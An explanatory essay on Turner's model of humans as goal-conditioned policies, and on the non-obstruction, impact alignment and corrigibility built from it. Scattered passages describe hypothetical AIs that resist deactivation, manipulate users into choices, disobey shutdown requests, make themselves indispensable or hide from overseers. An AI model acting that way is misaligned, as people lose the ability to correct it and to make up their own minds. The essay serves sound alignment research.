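# Modelling a human as a policy paired with payoff functions, and whether people have payoffs at all

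## What does it mean to model a person as a policy plus a goal?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people want, or at least does not leave them worse off. Most of its theory is about machines, but some also needs a model of the person the machine serves. One such model has two parts. The first is a goal, represented by a payoff function that assigns a number to each way events can end, with higher numbers meaning better for that goal. The second is a function that turns any goal into behaviour. For the goal "paint the walls blue", its output is whatever this particular person would do to get the walls blue.

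Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed the model in November 2020 to ask whether an AI system would get in a person's way, whatever that person wanted. In the same text, Turner called the idea that a human has an actual payoff function unrealistic, so the model may well give people something they lack. How much this matters depends on how the model is used, because some of its conclusions require the person to have a payoff function, while others use payoff functions only to write down goals.

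### Policies, game trees and payoffs

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations where the result depends on what several agents do, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward.

Maya lives across a bay from her office. She can drive over the bridge and arrive on time, or she can go to the quay for the ferry. The ferry operator then either sails, in which case Maya arrives early, or cancels. If the operator cancels, Maya chooses again between waiting for the next boat and arriving late, or going home and working from there.

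A game tree is a diagram of such a situation. Each branching point is a moment when somebody has to act, each branch is an available action, and each tip is a way the game can end. Maya's tree has three branching points (two hers, one the operator's) and four endings. In the standard definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* follows, each ending stands for one complete path through the tree. If Maya could also choose never to leave home, "worked from home after a wasted trip to the quay" and "worked from home all day" would be separate endings, even though she spends the afternoon at the same desk in both. A number attached to an ending can therefore reflect the path taken as well as the final situation.

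A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it could face. "Drive over the bridge" is incomplete as a policy for Maya because it leaves out what she would do at the quay after a cancellation. Adding "if ever stranded at the quay, go home" completes it. The policy needs this second part even though a person who drives never gets stranded at the quay. Game theorists usually call such a complete plan a "strategy", while reinforcement learning researchers call it a "policy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it as a "programme of play". The rule can depend only on what the agent knows at the time, so if Maya cannot see the sea from her house, her first move cannot depend on the waves. An agent can have a policy without deliberating, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it.

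Now suppose the goal is to spend as much of the day in the office as possible. A payoff function for this goal might give 10 to arriving early, 6 to arriving on time, 2 to arriving late and 0 to working from home. The bridge yields 6 for certain. The ferry's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the operator cancels one morning in five, going to the quay and waiting out any cancellation has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so the ferry is the better choice for this goal.

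The ferry is the worse choice if the goal is instead to be at the office desk by nine, with a payoff of 1 for arriving early or on time and 0 for the other two outcomes. The bridge then has an expected payoff of 1 and the ferry 0.8.

### The function from goals to policies

Turner calls the second part of the model the human policy function, or pol. It takes a goal P and returns pol(P), the policy this person would follow to pursue P. If Maya is competent and knows how often the ferry sails, then for the goal of office time her pol returns "take the ferry, and wait if it does not sail", and for the goal of being there by nine it returns "take the bridge" (plus some instruction for what to do at the quay).

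Maya's pol describes what she would do given a goal. It doesn't specify which goal she actually has, if she has one. Perhaps she cares about being there by nine and not at all about long hours. Her pol still has an entry for long hours, which describes what she would do if long hours were her goal.

Her neighbour Tom faces the same tree. He once spent a miserable morning on the quay and now believes that the ferry hardly ever sails, so his pol returns the bridge for both goals. Tom and Maya could want the same thing and still act differently. In the model, pol captures that difference, along with everything else about a person that affects how they pursue a goal, including knowledge, skill, habit and error. Turner describes pol(P) as the person's best plan for P, but "best" has to mean the best that this person would manage, because Turner also uses pol to account for the limits of human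 ability.

Later work separates behaviour from value in a similar way. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies an AI system that a person may ask to shut down. One example is a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking, even though a given user may not value the conversation. The model includes a utility, or payoff, function for the human and a separate rule that determines when the human asks for shutdown. That rule can be anything, whereas an earlier model of the same problem allowed only humans who choose rationally or nearly so.

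### The setting Turner had in mind

Turner's game has two players, a person and an AI. The person moves first and decides whether to switch the AI on. The AI is defined only by its policy, which determines how it acts if it is switched on. It does not have to maximise a payoff function, have goals of any kind, or represent the person, so a calculator could fill the role.

The person's policy depends on their goal, but the AI has a single policy that cannot depend directly on that goal, because only the person knows it. This difference is the reason for having pol. An AI that leaves the person some control over the outcome can be compatible with many goals at once, since the person will steer towards a different outcome for each.

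Turner wanted to explain why researchers value corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. They worry that a capable AI with a slightly wrong objective might resist correction. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 dissertation, gives a formal version of this worry, in which most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. (A reward function in reinforcement learning plays much the same part as a payoff function does here.) The 2020 model focuses on the person instead, comparing what they could achieve for each goal with the AI on and with it off. Turner calls an AI "non-obstructive" if it does not lower the person's expected payoff for any goal in a chosen set S. On this account, much of the benefit of corrigibility comes from its tendency to produce non-obstruction.

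Turner's stated reason for continuing with a model that has an unrealistic person in it was to understand corrigibility and alignment in two-player games first. That is a fair reason to start there, but it doesn't show that what holds in the game also holds for people who have no payoff function. Checking that requires looking at exactly where payoff functions enter.

### Three assumptions

They enter in more than one place. The model makes three assumptions about people, and Turner's own caveats are spread across all of them.

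The *representation assumption* is that every goal that matters can be written as a payoff function. This is easily met for an invented goal, such as having blue walls, by assigning 1 to every ending with blue walls and 0 to the rest. It is a much stronger claim about a goal like being a good parent, because it is far from clear that every pair of endings, let alone every pair of gambles, has a definite order. Turner called this assumption crucial and warned that non-obstruction may become incoherent as it is relaxed.

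Modelling a person this way also requires the *behaviour assumption*, that there is a fact about what the person would do for each goal, including goals they do not hold. Turner conceded that nobody can work out this function from goals to behaviour for a real human, but replied that a tool for conceptual analysis does not require it. This explains why the function can be unknown, but it must still exist, so there must be a definite answer to what Maya would do if she wanted nothing except paperclips.

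The *possession assumption* is that the person actually has one of these payoff functions. Turner called this assumption unrealistic. One can reject it and keep the other two assumptions. Maya might have no settled view on whether long hours or punctuality matters more, and it could still be true that each goal has a payoff function and that she would take the ferry for one and the bridge for the other.

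Non-obstruction does not use the possession assumption. Suppose a new operator takes over the ferry and sails in all weathers, but only once the boat is full, so that passengers arrive on time and never early. The change sets Maya back for the goal of office time, because the most she can now get is 6, down from 8.4. It does not set her back for the goal of being there by nine, because she takes the bridge and gets 1 as before. Working this out requires the two payoff functions, Maya's policy for each, and the operator's rule. It does not require knowing which goal is Maya's, or whether she has one. Checking a larger set S of goals takes the same kinds of information.

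Turner's argument for building such an AI goes further. Turner argues, roughly, that even if engineers could align an AI perfectly with any objective, they could not simply align it with ours, because we do not know what ours is, so they should build an AI that works out well for many objectives we might have. "Our objective" here means the one payoff function that people really have, which Turner treats as a hidden fact to hedge against. The argument therefore depends on the possession assumption, as Turner noted in passing. If there is no such function, people cannot be ignorant of it. The comparison over S still gives the same result, but getting from "no goal in S suffers" to "this person does not suffer" takes further argument.

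People disagree about what it means to "have" a payoff function. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility so that it no longer referred to anything in the mind. On that view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as standard in economics since the 1950s, a person's utility is whatever their behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. Anyone whose choices are regular enough then has a payoff function more or less by definition. This definition fits badly with pol. If Tom's goal is whatever his choices promote, then Tom, who always takes the bridge, must be pursuing a goal that the bridge serves well, and we cannot say that he wants office time and goes about it badly. A model that separates people's goals from their skill in pursuing them has to treat goals as something more than the choices.

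### When preferences fit a payoff function

There is a standard answer to the question of when someone's preferences can take the form of expected payoffs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in the 1940s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out in detail. It concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. This suits the model, because once both players have a policy, the result is a lottery over the endings of the game. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

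- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

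A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a payoff function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The theorem shows only that this function exists, and leaves open whether anything in the person's head corresponds to it. The axioms are also strict, and many people violate one of them, independence, in a choice between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

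We need lotteries because a ranking of endings alone does not settle what to do under uncertainty. If the payoff for arriving on time in the first version of Maya's commute rises from 6 to 9, the order of the four endings stays the same, but the bridge, at 9, now beats the ferry, at 8.4. So the sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter, and preferences among gambles reveal them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be worth 0.75. If Amsterdam is worth 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must be worth 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

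A person's preferences determine their payoff function only up to its scale and zero point, much as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. Carey and Everitt can therefore let 0 stand for a neutral level of human utility without loss of generality, since adding a constant to a utility function can put its zero at any level.

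Since P and a rescaled copy of P are the same goal in Turner's model, pol should return the same policy for both. We can safely compare "AI on" with "AI off" for a single goal, because rescaling affects both scores alike and preserves their order. Scores for different goals aren't comparable in this way, so we can't conclude from Maya's 8.4 for office time and 1 for punctuality that she is better at the first. A tolerance such as "at most one point worse" also means nothing until someone fixes the scale. Turner thinks of a person's power as their average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution, and computing that average requires a common scale for all the goals, such as one with the worst ending at 0 and the best at 1. Preferences alone don't determine this scale, and a different choice can change which of two AIs seems to leave the person with more power.

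## How does the model work in a small game?

Turner's illustration has three possible endings: pancakes, donuts and dogs. The person moves first and either leaves the AI off or switches it on. If the AI is off, the person can pick only donuts or dogs. If it is on, the AI ends the game by picking any one of the three.

Turner attached no numbers to these endings. Here are made-up payoffs for three goals the person might have:

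| Goal | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| P2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| P3 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the person's pol is flawless, meaning it always reaches the best available ending. With the AI off, the person picks donuts for P1 and gets 4, dogs for P2 and gets 10, and donuts for P3 and gets 10. Turner calls these numbers attainable utilities. The attainable utility of a goal P is the expected payoff for P when the person follows pol(P) and the AI follows its own policy.

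If the AI's policy is to pick pancakes, switching it on changes the three attainable utilities to 10, 3 and 6. That is a gain of 6 for P1, a loss of 7 for P2 and a loss of 4 for P3. An AI that picks donuts or dogs also sets back at least one goal. The next table gives the attainable utilities with each AI on, and in brackets the change from leaving it off:

| What the AI does | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
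| Picks pancakes | 10 (+6) | 3 (−7) | 6 (−4) |
| Picks donuts | 4 (0) | 5 (−5) | 10 (0) |
| Picks dogs | 0 (−4) | 10 (0) | 0 (−10) |
| Lets the person pick any of the three | 10 (+6) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |

The last row needs a branch that isn't in Turner's tree, where the AI hands the choice back. P1 gains because pancakes are now available, and the other two goals lose nothing.

### Non-obstruction and impact alignment

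Write AU(P, on) for the attainable utility of P with a given AI switched on, and AU(P, off) for the same thing with the AI off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

AU(P, on) ≥ AU(P, off) for every P in S.

When S contains all three goals, the AI that hands back the choice meets this condition, but the pancake AI does not. Both meet it when S contains only P1. So calling an AI non-obstructive means little without specifying S. Turner mostly leaves S open, but excludes "silly" goals such as "no AI is ever activated", which every AI obstructs once activated.

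Turner says the condition can permit a very small loss. The comparison covers a reasonable period, perhaps a year, because another powerful AI might transform the world after that. Ideally the condition would also hold at every later point in the game, but Turner checks only the first move for simplicity.

Non-obstruction depends on what would actually happen, regardless of what anybody intended. Turner acknowledges that this has some odd results. If switching on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events, the AI is obstructive. If a hostile AI is about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first is non-obstructive, because people would have lost everything with it off too. The second case matters because "off" means a world without this particular AI, which may still contain others, and the worse that world is, the easier the test is to pass.

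The same two quantities give Turner a scale of impact alignment, which concerns whether an AI's actual effects are good for a goal. (Intent alignment concerns whether the AI is honestly trying to help.) For a fixed pol, an AI's policy is:

- maximally impact aligned with P if no other AI policy gives a higher AU(P, on);
- impact aligned with P if AU(P, on) > AU(P, off);
- non-obstructive with respect to P if AU(P, on) ≥ AU(P, off);
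- impact unaligned with P if AU(P, on) < AU(P, off);
- maximally impact unaligned with P if no other AI policy gives a lower AU(P, on).

Non-obstruction is therefore a weak form of impact alignment. Unlike the other grades, the two "maximal" grades compare the AI with other possible AIs and ignore the off position. An AI that picks dogs is maximally impact aligned with P2, because no AI could deliver more than 10. But it isn't impact aligned with P2, because the person would have got 10 with the AI off. If every possible AI did harm, the least harmful one would still be maximally impact aligned.

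### When the person makes mistakes

So far the person has played perfectly. Now suppose that, with the AI off, the person picks the better of donuts and dogs only with probability r, and the worse one otherwise. The attainable utilities with the AI off become:

- P1: 4r
- P2: 10r + 5(1 − r) = 5 + 5r
- P3: 10r

The pancake AI still delivers 10, 3 and 6, since the person has no move left once it is on. It obstructs P3 only if 10r is more than 6, that is, if r is above 0.6. Switching the AI on loses the person 2 points at r = 0.8 and makes no difference at r = 0.6. Someone who picks at random (r = 0.5) gains 1 point by switching it on, even though the AI ignores what they want. For P2, pancakes are the worst ending. The attainable utility with the AI off never falls below 5, so the pancake AI obstructs P2 however badly the person chooses.

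The AI's policy is the same throughout, so whether it obstructs P3 also depends on the person. Turner wanted this dependence, and argued that any analysis of alignment that ignored human cognitive abilities would be obviously flawed. Turner's example goes in the other direction. If people were vastly superintelligent, they could switch on a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips and still achieve most of what they could before.

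Mistakes also matter when the AI hands back the choice. Suppose the person now picks the best of the three endings with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. For P2 the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.8, compared with 9 when the AI is off. The payoff is lower because the AI has added an option that is useless for P2 and that the person sometimes picks by accident. A loss of 0.2 would fall within a small tolerance, but extra options don't guarantee non-obstruction for a person who makes mistakes. People disagree about how serious a problem poor human policies are for the whole idea.

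### Attainable utility landscapes

Three goals fit in a table, but for a large set of goals, Turner draws a graph with the goals along the horizontal axis and attainable utility on the vertical axis. One line shows the values with the AI off, and another shows them with the AI on. Turner calls the attainable utilities of many goals, viewed together, the attainable utility landscape.

The idea comes from Turner's earlier work on what it means for an event to matter to somebody. If the sea covers a forest, a deer becomes less able to survive there and a fish becomes more able to. The landscape includes both effects, and describing it doesn't require deciding whether the flood was bad. Turner also proved that in finite, deterministic environments, one can reconstruct how the environment works from the best achievable value for every reward function, and vice versa. The proof assumes an agent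 who plays optimally. A real person's landscape also depends on that person's pol, so one can't simply infer how the world works from it.

With the AI off, Turner draws a nearly flat line, on the view that people can do a fair number of different things if they try. Switching on a paperclip maximiser, the field's stock example of an AI with a worthless objective, replaces this with a tall spike at "paperclips" and almost nothing on either side. An empowering AI, which makes people more capable in general and then lets them decide what to do, raises the line at every goal. Turner's mixed case is an AI that is very good at painting things blue, helps somewhat with most other goals, and prevents torture. It is non-obstructive with respect to every goal in the picture except torture.

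Turner suspects that most policies that are optimal for some reward function produce a spike. If so, the designers of a powerful maximiser have a very small target, and they must hit it in terms of what humans can attain, which may differ from what the AI can attain for itself.

The scores for different goals in these pictures have no common scale, so how far a spike rises above its neighbours depends on how one scales the payoffs. So does the area between the two lines, which Turner treats as the AI's overall impact. Non-obstruction avoids this problem because it compares the two lines at one goal at a time.

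Other researchers have since tried to turn the empowering case into a training objective. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) discusses assistants that, without modelling a person's goals, maximise their "effective empowerment", roughly the range of future states they could bring about. If two people are locked in separate rooms and one has a key, that person has more effective empowerment, even if they never use the key. Attainable utility, by contrast, depends on pol, so the key does not raise it for any goal if the person would never think to try it. The paper focuses on bystanders, because an assistant trained to empower one person can leave another unable to reach states that were previously open to them. Turner's game has only one human, so the landscape could rise at every goal even if a neighbour were worse off as a result.

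*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is closer to Turner's approach. It proposes measuring human power by people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't have to know or learn anyone's actual goals, which the paper treats as changeable and perhaps impossible to identify.

### How one fixed policy can serve many goals

The AI's one policy cannot depend directly on the person's goal, so it can favour some goals over others. The pancake AI does, because once it is on, the ending is the same whatever the person wants. Whether that ending suits the person depends on whether the designers guessed their goal correctly.

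The AI that hands back the choice also has a fixed policy, but the game ends in pancakes if the person's goal is P1, dogs if it is P2 and donuts if it is P3, because the person's last move depends on the goal. Turner counts a well-meaning dictator as obstructive for the same reason. An AI that takes over and enforces the values people had when they switched it on serves those values but is bad for most of the others they could have had.

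In theory, a single policy can be maximally impact aligned with nearly every goal. On each turn, the person makes a move and names a goal, and the AI does whatever is best for that goal given how this person plays. The AI follows the same rule even if the named goal changes between turns. Turner expects a trade-off in practice between how strongly an AI helps and how many goals it avoids obstructing. The person's behaviour also has to vary with the goal. If someone's pol returns "pick donuts" for all three goals, giving them the choice makes no difference.

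### The shoe-shopping test

An AI can formally leave every choice to a person and still determine the outcome by manipulating them. Turner's test for this uses the example of asking an AI to help you buy shoes. If you would have bought blue shoes no matter what you wanted at first, the AI has probably manipulated you, because with an honest adviser, what you buy depends on what you like.

Suppose an AI in the small game offers the person all three endings but always talks them into pancakes. The attainable utilities are then 10, 3 and 6, the same as if the AI had picked pancakes itself. No separate rule against manipulation is necessary, because the person's policy already includes how they respond to persuasion, so the harm counts as a loss for P2 and P3.

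Turner was right to say only "probably", because a shop that stocked only blue shoes would produce the same pattern. Non-obstruction also misses some manipulation, because it rules out only manipulation that leaves the person worse off than they would be with the AI off. Carey and Everitt note a similar problem with their own version of corrigibility, which would allow an AI to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the net effect was good for them. Many people would still object to the manipulation, but a comparison of attainable utilities doesn't capture that objection unless S includes a goal such as making up one's own mind.

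### From non-obstruction to corrigibility

Turner's case for corrigibility starts from the idea that people care about an AI's effects because those effects change their ability to get what they want. Engineers don't know which objective is ours (assuming we have one), so Turner wants them to hedge across many. At a minimum, that hedge requires non-obstruction for a wide set S of objectives.

It is very hard to know, before switching an AI on, that it will be non-obstructive for a wide S. Turner proposes corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction, so that people can step in if the AI starts steering toward outcomes they dislike. Turner argues that this works because people are far more likely to act on their own goals correctly than to design an AI whose policy does so for them.

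If corrigibility is only a means, an AI could have it without achieving the end it serves, or achieve that end without it, and Turner gives examples of both. An AI might accept any correction but act so fast that nobody can correct it in time. Another might go into hiding, return the little energy it had used, and destroy itself once people had built a friendly AI. People can't correct this second AI, but it doesn't set them back. An AI that empowers people could also be impossible to correct, and Turner thinks it would be odd to hold this against it. In practice, Turner would still want to be able to correct it, since its designers could be wrong about how empowering it is.

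Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought this account understated the benefits of corrigibility. He argued that if an AI is slow enough for people to keep correcting it, they can keep making it more useful and end up better off than without it. Turner replied that corrigibility in the narrow sense secures non-obstruction at best, and that broader uses of the word are about intent alignment. They disagree partly about terminology, but Shah's point seems right even for the narrow sense. In the small game, someone pursuing P1 gains nothing from the AI that picks donuts, but if they can correct it, they can make it pick pancakes and gain 6.

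Michael Dennis, commenting on Turner's proposal, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt proved a version of this for AI systems that a person can ask to shut down. They pair each change in the human's utility function with a change in behaviour, much as Turner pairs P with pol(P). An AI is non-obstructive if, for each pair on a list, the human expects to do at least as well as if the AI shut down.

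Their result uses two further properties. An AI is obedient if it shuts down whenever the human asks. A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. Carey and Everitt show that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every paired change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. If the AI is obedient and ensures vigilance, the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, and the AI complies. To prove the converse, they take an AI that sometimes disobeys or sometimes fails to ensure vigilance, and construct a change of goal that makes this failure as harmful as they like.

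The second half of the proof assumes that we can choose any goal, including contrived ones. If S is narrower, an AI that nobody can shut down may still be non-obstructive, as the AI in hiding is.

Carey and Everitt's chatbot example shows why knowing what someone wants isn't enough. The chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it has worked out the user's values and so shuts down exactly when it should. If the user's values changed so that they only wanted the chatbot to obey, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it shut down, so the chatbot is obstructive. A chatbot that follows instructions without manipulating the user passes this test.

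Carey and Everitt conclude that non-obstruction can motivate corrigibility. Their theorem doesn't cover people who become less watchful when their goals change. It also doesn't rule out an AI making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never ask it to shut down. This is possible because Carey and Everitt compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down after it has had a chance to act. Turner instead compares letting the AI run with never switching it on, in which case nobody has come to depend on it.

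## What would a person do if given a different goal?

The behaviour assumption requires, for every possible goal, a definite answer to what Maya would do if she had it. Whether there is one depends on what pol(P) means, and "the person's best plan for P" has at least three readings. On the *optimal reading*, pol(P) is the best plan available to anyone in that position with that information. On the *effort reading*, it is what this person would manage if they tried as hard as they could. On the *prediction reading*, it is what they would actually do if P were their goal, including when they make little effort.

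Tom distrusts the ferry. For the goal of office time, his optimal plan is to take it anyway and wait out any cancellation, which is worth 8.4. Suppose that if he really tried, he would look up the ferry's record and start using it again, but would go home after a cancellation because he could not stand another wait on the quay. That is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. In practice, he would drive, which is worth 6. Under the new operator, the ferry always sails but never arrives early, so no plan can yield more than 6. Tom therefore loses 2.4 on the optimal reading, 2 on the effort reading and nothing on the prediction reading.

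Turner's text supports different readings in different places. Turner calls pol(P) the human's best plan and remarks that people without an AI can do many different things "if we put our minds to it", which suggests the effort reading. Turner treats the optimal reading as a special case by discussing what follows if pol always returns an optimal policy. That condition would be redundant if pol were optimal by definition. Non-obstruction fits the prediction reading best, because it depends on what would actually happen. Turner also asks how the results would change if pol were irrational in different ways.

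An awkward consequence of the prediction reading is that an AI could take away every option people neglect without obstructing anyone. Someone who values having options for their own sake may therefore prefer the effort reading. But the prediction reading is the easiest to test, because experimental economists already routinely give people new goals and watch what they do.

### Paying people to have a goal

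Economic theory predicts prices from what buyers and sellers want, but outside the laboratory nobody knows exactly what that is. In *Experimental economics*, Vernon Smith (1976) described a solution called induced value. The experimenter invents a commodity with no use of its own and promises a buyer, say, $5 for the first unit she acquires and $3 for the second. She keeps the difference between these sums and what she paid. If units cost $4 each, she earns the most by buying exactly one, whatever she wants the money for. When he later restated the method, Smith compared a participant without such a promise to an investor who has no claim on Chrysler's earnings and so no reason to buy its stock.

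The method assumes nonsatiation, which means that if two options cost nothing to choose and differ only in how much money they bring, people take the one that brings more. Smith later added more conditions. Earnings have to depend on what participants do, in a way they understand, so a flat fee for turning up doesn't give them a new goal. Earnings also have to outweigh whatever else people care about during the session, such as avoiding boredom or enjoying a win. Participants should know only their own payoffs, so that they have less reason to act on envy or generosity.

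Even when all this holds, people paid in money may rank outcomes as the experimenter intended but value the differences between them differently. Many people would take a certain $4 over an even chance of $10 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $5 on average, because the first few dollars matter more to them than the last few. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf proposed paying in lottery tickets instead, so that each point a participant earns adds, for example, one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms should then maximise expected points, however much they dislike risk. When Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink tried this in 1999, their participants strayed even further from maximising expected points than participants paid in cash did.

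When people in an experimental market are given a profit goal, they trade much as theory predicts. In the first test in a 1962 paper by Smith, 11 students acted as buyers and 11 as sellers. Each buyer had a card with the most they could pay for one unit, from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents. Each seller had a card with the least they could accept, from $0.75 up to $3.25. Nobody saw anyone else's card, and they traded by calling out bids and offers. If everyone pursues the profit defined by their card, theory predicts six trades per period at around $2.00. The average prices over five trading periods were $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03, with five to seven trades in each period. Smith had not yet made cash payment part of the method, so the students pursued these profits without being paid them.

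This is good evidence that people can take up an arbitrary goal for an hour, but much weaker evidence about anyone's policy. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran similar markets with computer traders that bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss. These traders captured nearly all the available gains from trade. A market can therefore perform about as theory predicts even when its traders have very poor policies.

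### When participants' own goals show through

In other experiments, participants give up money they could have kept. In a dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The experimenter's payoff function is the amount the person keeps, so it is highest when they give nothing. In a 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred such experiments, Christoph Engel found that people gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, and about 17% split the money equally.

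People's goals are less clear in a public-goods game. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token that a player puts in a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens, so a player who cares only about their own tokens contributes nothing. Each player ends up with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. In the games covered by John Ledyard's 1995 survey, players typically contributed 40 to 60% of their tokens in the first round and less as they repeated the game.

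Players may contribute because they are pursuing their own earnings and haven't yet worked out how, or because they understand the game and want to help the group. James Andreoni separated these explanations in 1995 by paying some players according to their rank in the group, so that contributing could no longer make the group richer. Players who still contributed presumably did so out of confusion. On average, about 75% of the players cooperated, about half of them out of confusion and half out of kindness.

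Confusion about how to earn tokens is part of this person's pol for the goal of earning tokens, but kindness is not, because a kind player is pursuing a different goal. Experimenters can rarely be sure which of Andreoni's two categories they are seeing. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, notes that every test of a theory also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as adequate payoffs and clear instructions, which come up for discussion once the results are in. An experiment with induced values therefore measures what people do when they have their own goals plus a payment for P. When the payment far outweighs their other goals, their behaviour may be close to pol(P).

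### A formula for imperfect pursuit

Researchers who want to predict choices for a known goal need some way to allow for mistakes. The usual choice is the Boltzmann policy, also called the logit or softmax rule, which picks better actions more often without always picking the best. If Vᵢ is the expected payoff of option i, the probability of choosing it is

Pr(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain.

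If the payoff is office time, Maya's ferry plan is worth 8.4 and the bridge plan 6. She takes the ferry 77% of the time with β = 0.5, 92% with β = 1, and over 99% with β = 2. If the payoff is instead being there by nine, the bridge is worth 1 and the ferry 0.8, and with β = 1 she picks the better option, the bridge, only 55% of the time.

This doesn't mean Maya is worse at punctuality, because the formula depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying the punctuality payoffs by 10 raises her success rate to 88%, although the goal is the same. A Boltzmann policy therefore violates the requirement that pol return the same policy for P and a rescaled copy of P, unless one first fixes a common scale, as laboratory experiments do with money, or adjusts β for each goal.

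Games are more complicated because how good a player's options are depends on what the other players do, and those players make mistakes too. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) modelled each player as responding noisily to the others' actual, noisy behaviour. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a noisy response to the others.

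Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. If both show heads, Ann wins 9. If both show tails, she wins 1. If the coins differ, Ben wins 9. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy alone, Ann shows heads half the time and Ben shows heads one time in ten. Ann doesn't favour heads, even though it can win her nine times as much, because Ben could exploit that by always showing tails.

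If Ann and Ben both follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.4, Ann shows heads 65% of the time and Ben 25%. When Ben shows heads 25% of the time, heads is worth 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to Ann and tails 0.75, so the formula gives her 65%. When Ann shows heads 65% of the time, heads is worth 9 × 0.35 = 3.15 to Ben and tails 5.85, so the formula gives him 25%. In a game of this kind that Jack Ochs ran in 1995, players in Ann's position made the corresponding choice about 60% of the time and those in Ben's about 26%, which is much closer to 65% and 25% than to the Nash prediction of 50% and 10%. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted β in the same way to various experiments, choosing the value that made the observed choices most probable. They also proved that the logit version of their equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

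*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) points out that the theory needs restrictions on its error terms before any data could contradict it. The Boltzmann formula is one such restriction, because it makes mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose. It can't describe Tom's behaviour, because a Boltzmann policy with positive β picks the better of two options more than half the time, and Tom, who has a false belief about the ferry, picks the worse one every morning.

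### Learning the policy function from data

A recent alternative to using a formula is to train a model on what people did. A goal-conditioned policy is any model of behaviour that takes a goal as an input, and a language model could be one, since a prompt can state the goal in words. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and any feedback. The training scored Centaur only on its predictions of the participants' responses.

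Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried experiments that differed from anything in the training data. One was a treasure hunt retold with magic carpets, where Psych-101 had only a version with spaceships. Another was a gambling task with three options, while none of the gambling tasks in Psych-101 had three. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices, where lower is better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, and 0.56 means about 57%. Scores are comparable only within a row.

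| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets for spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a larger dataset, again found that Centaur predicted people better than its parent model did on tasks Centaur had not trained on.

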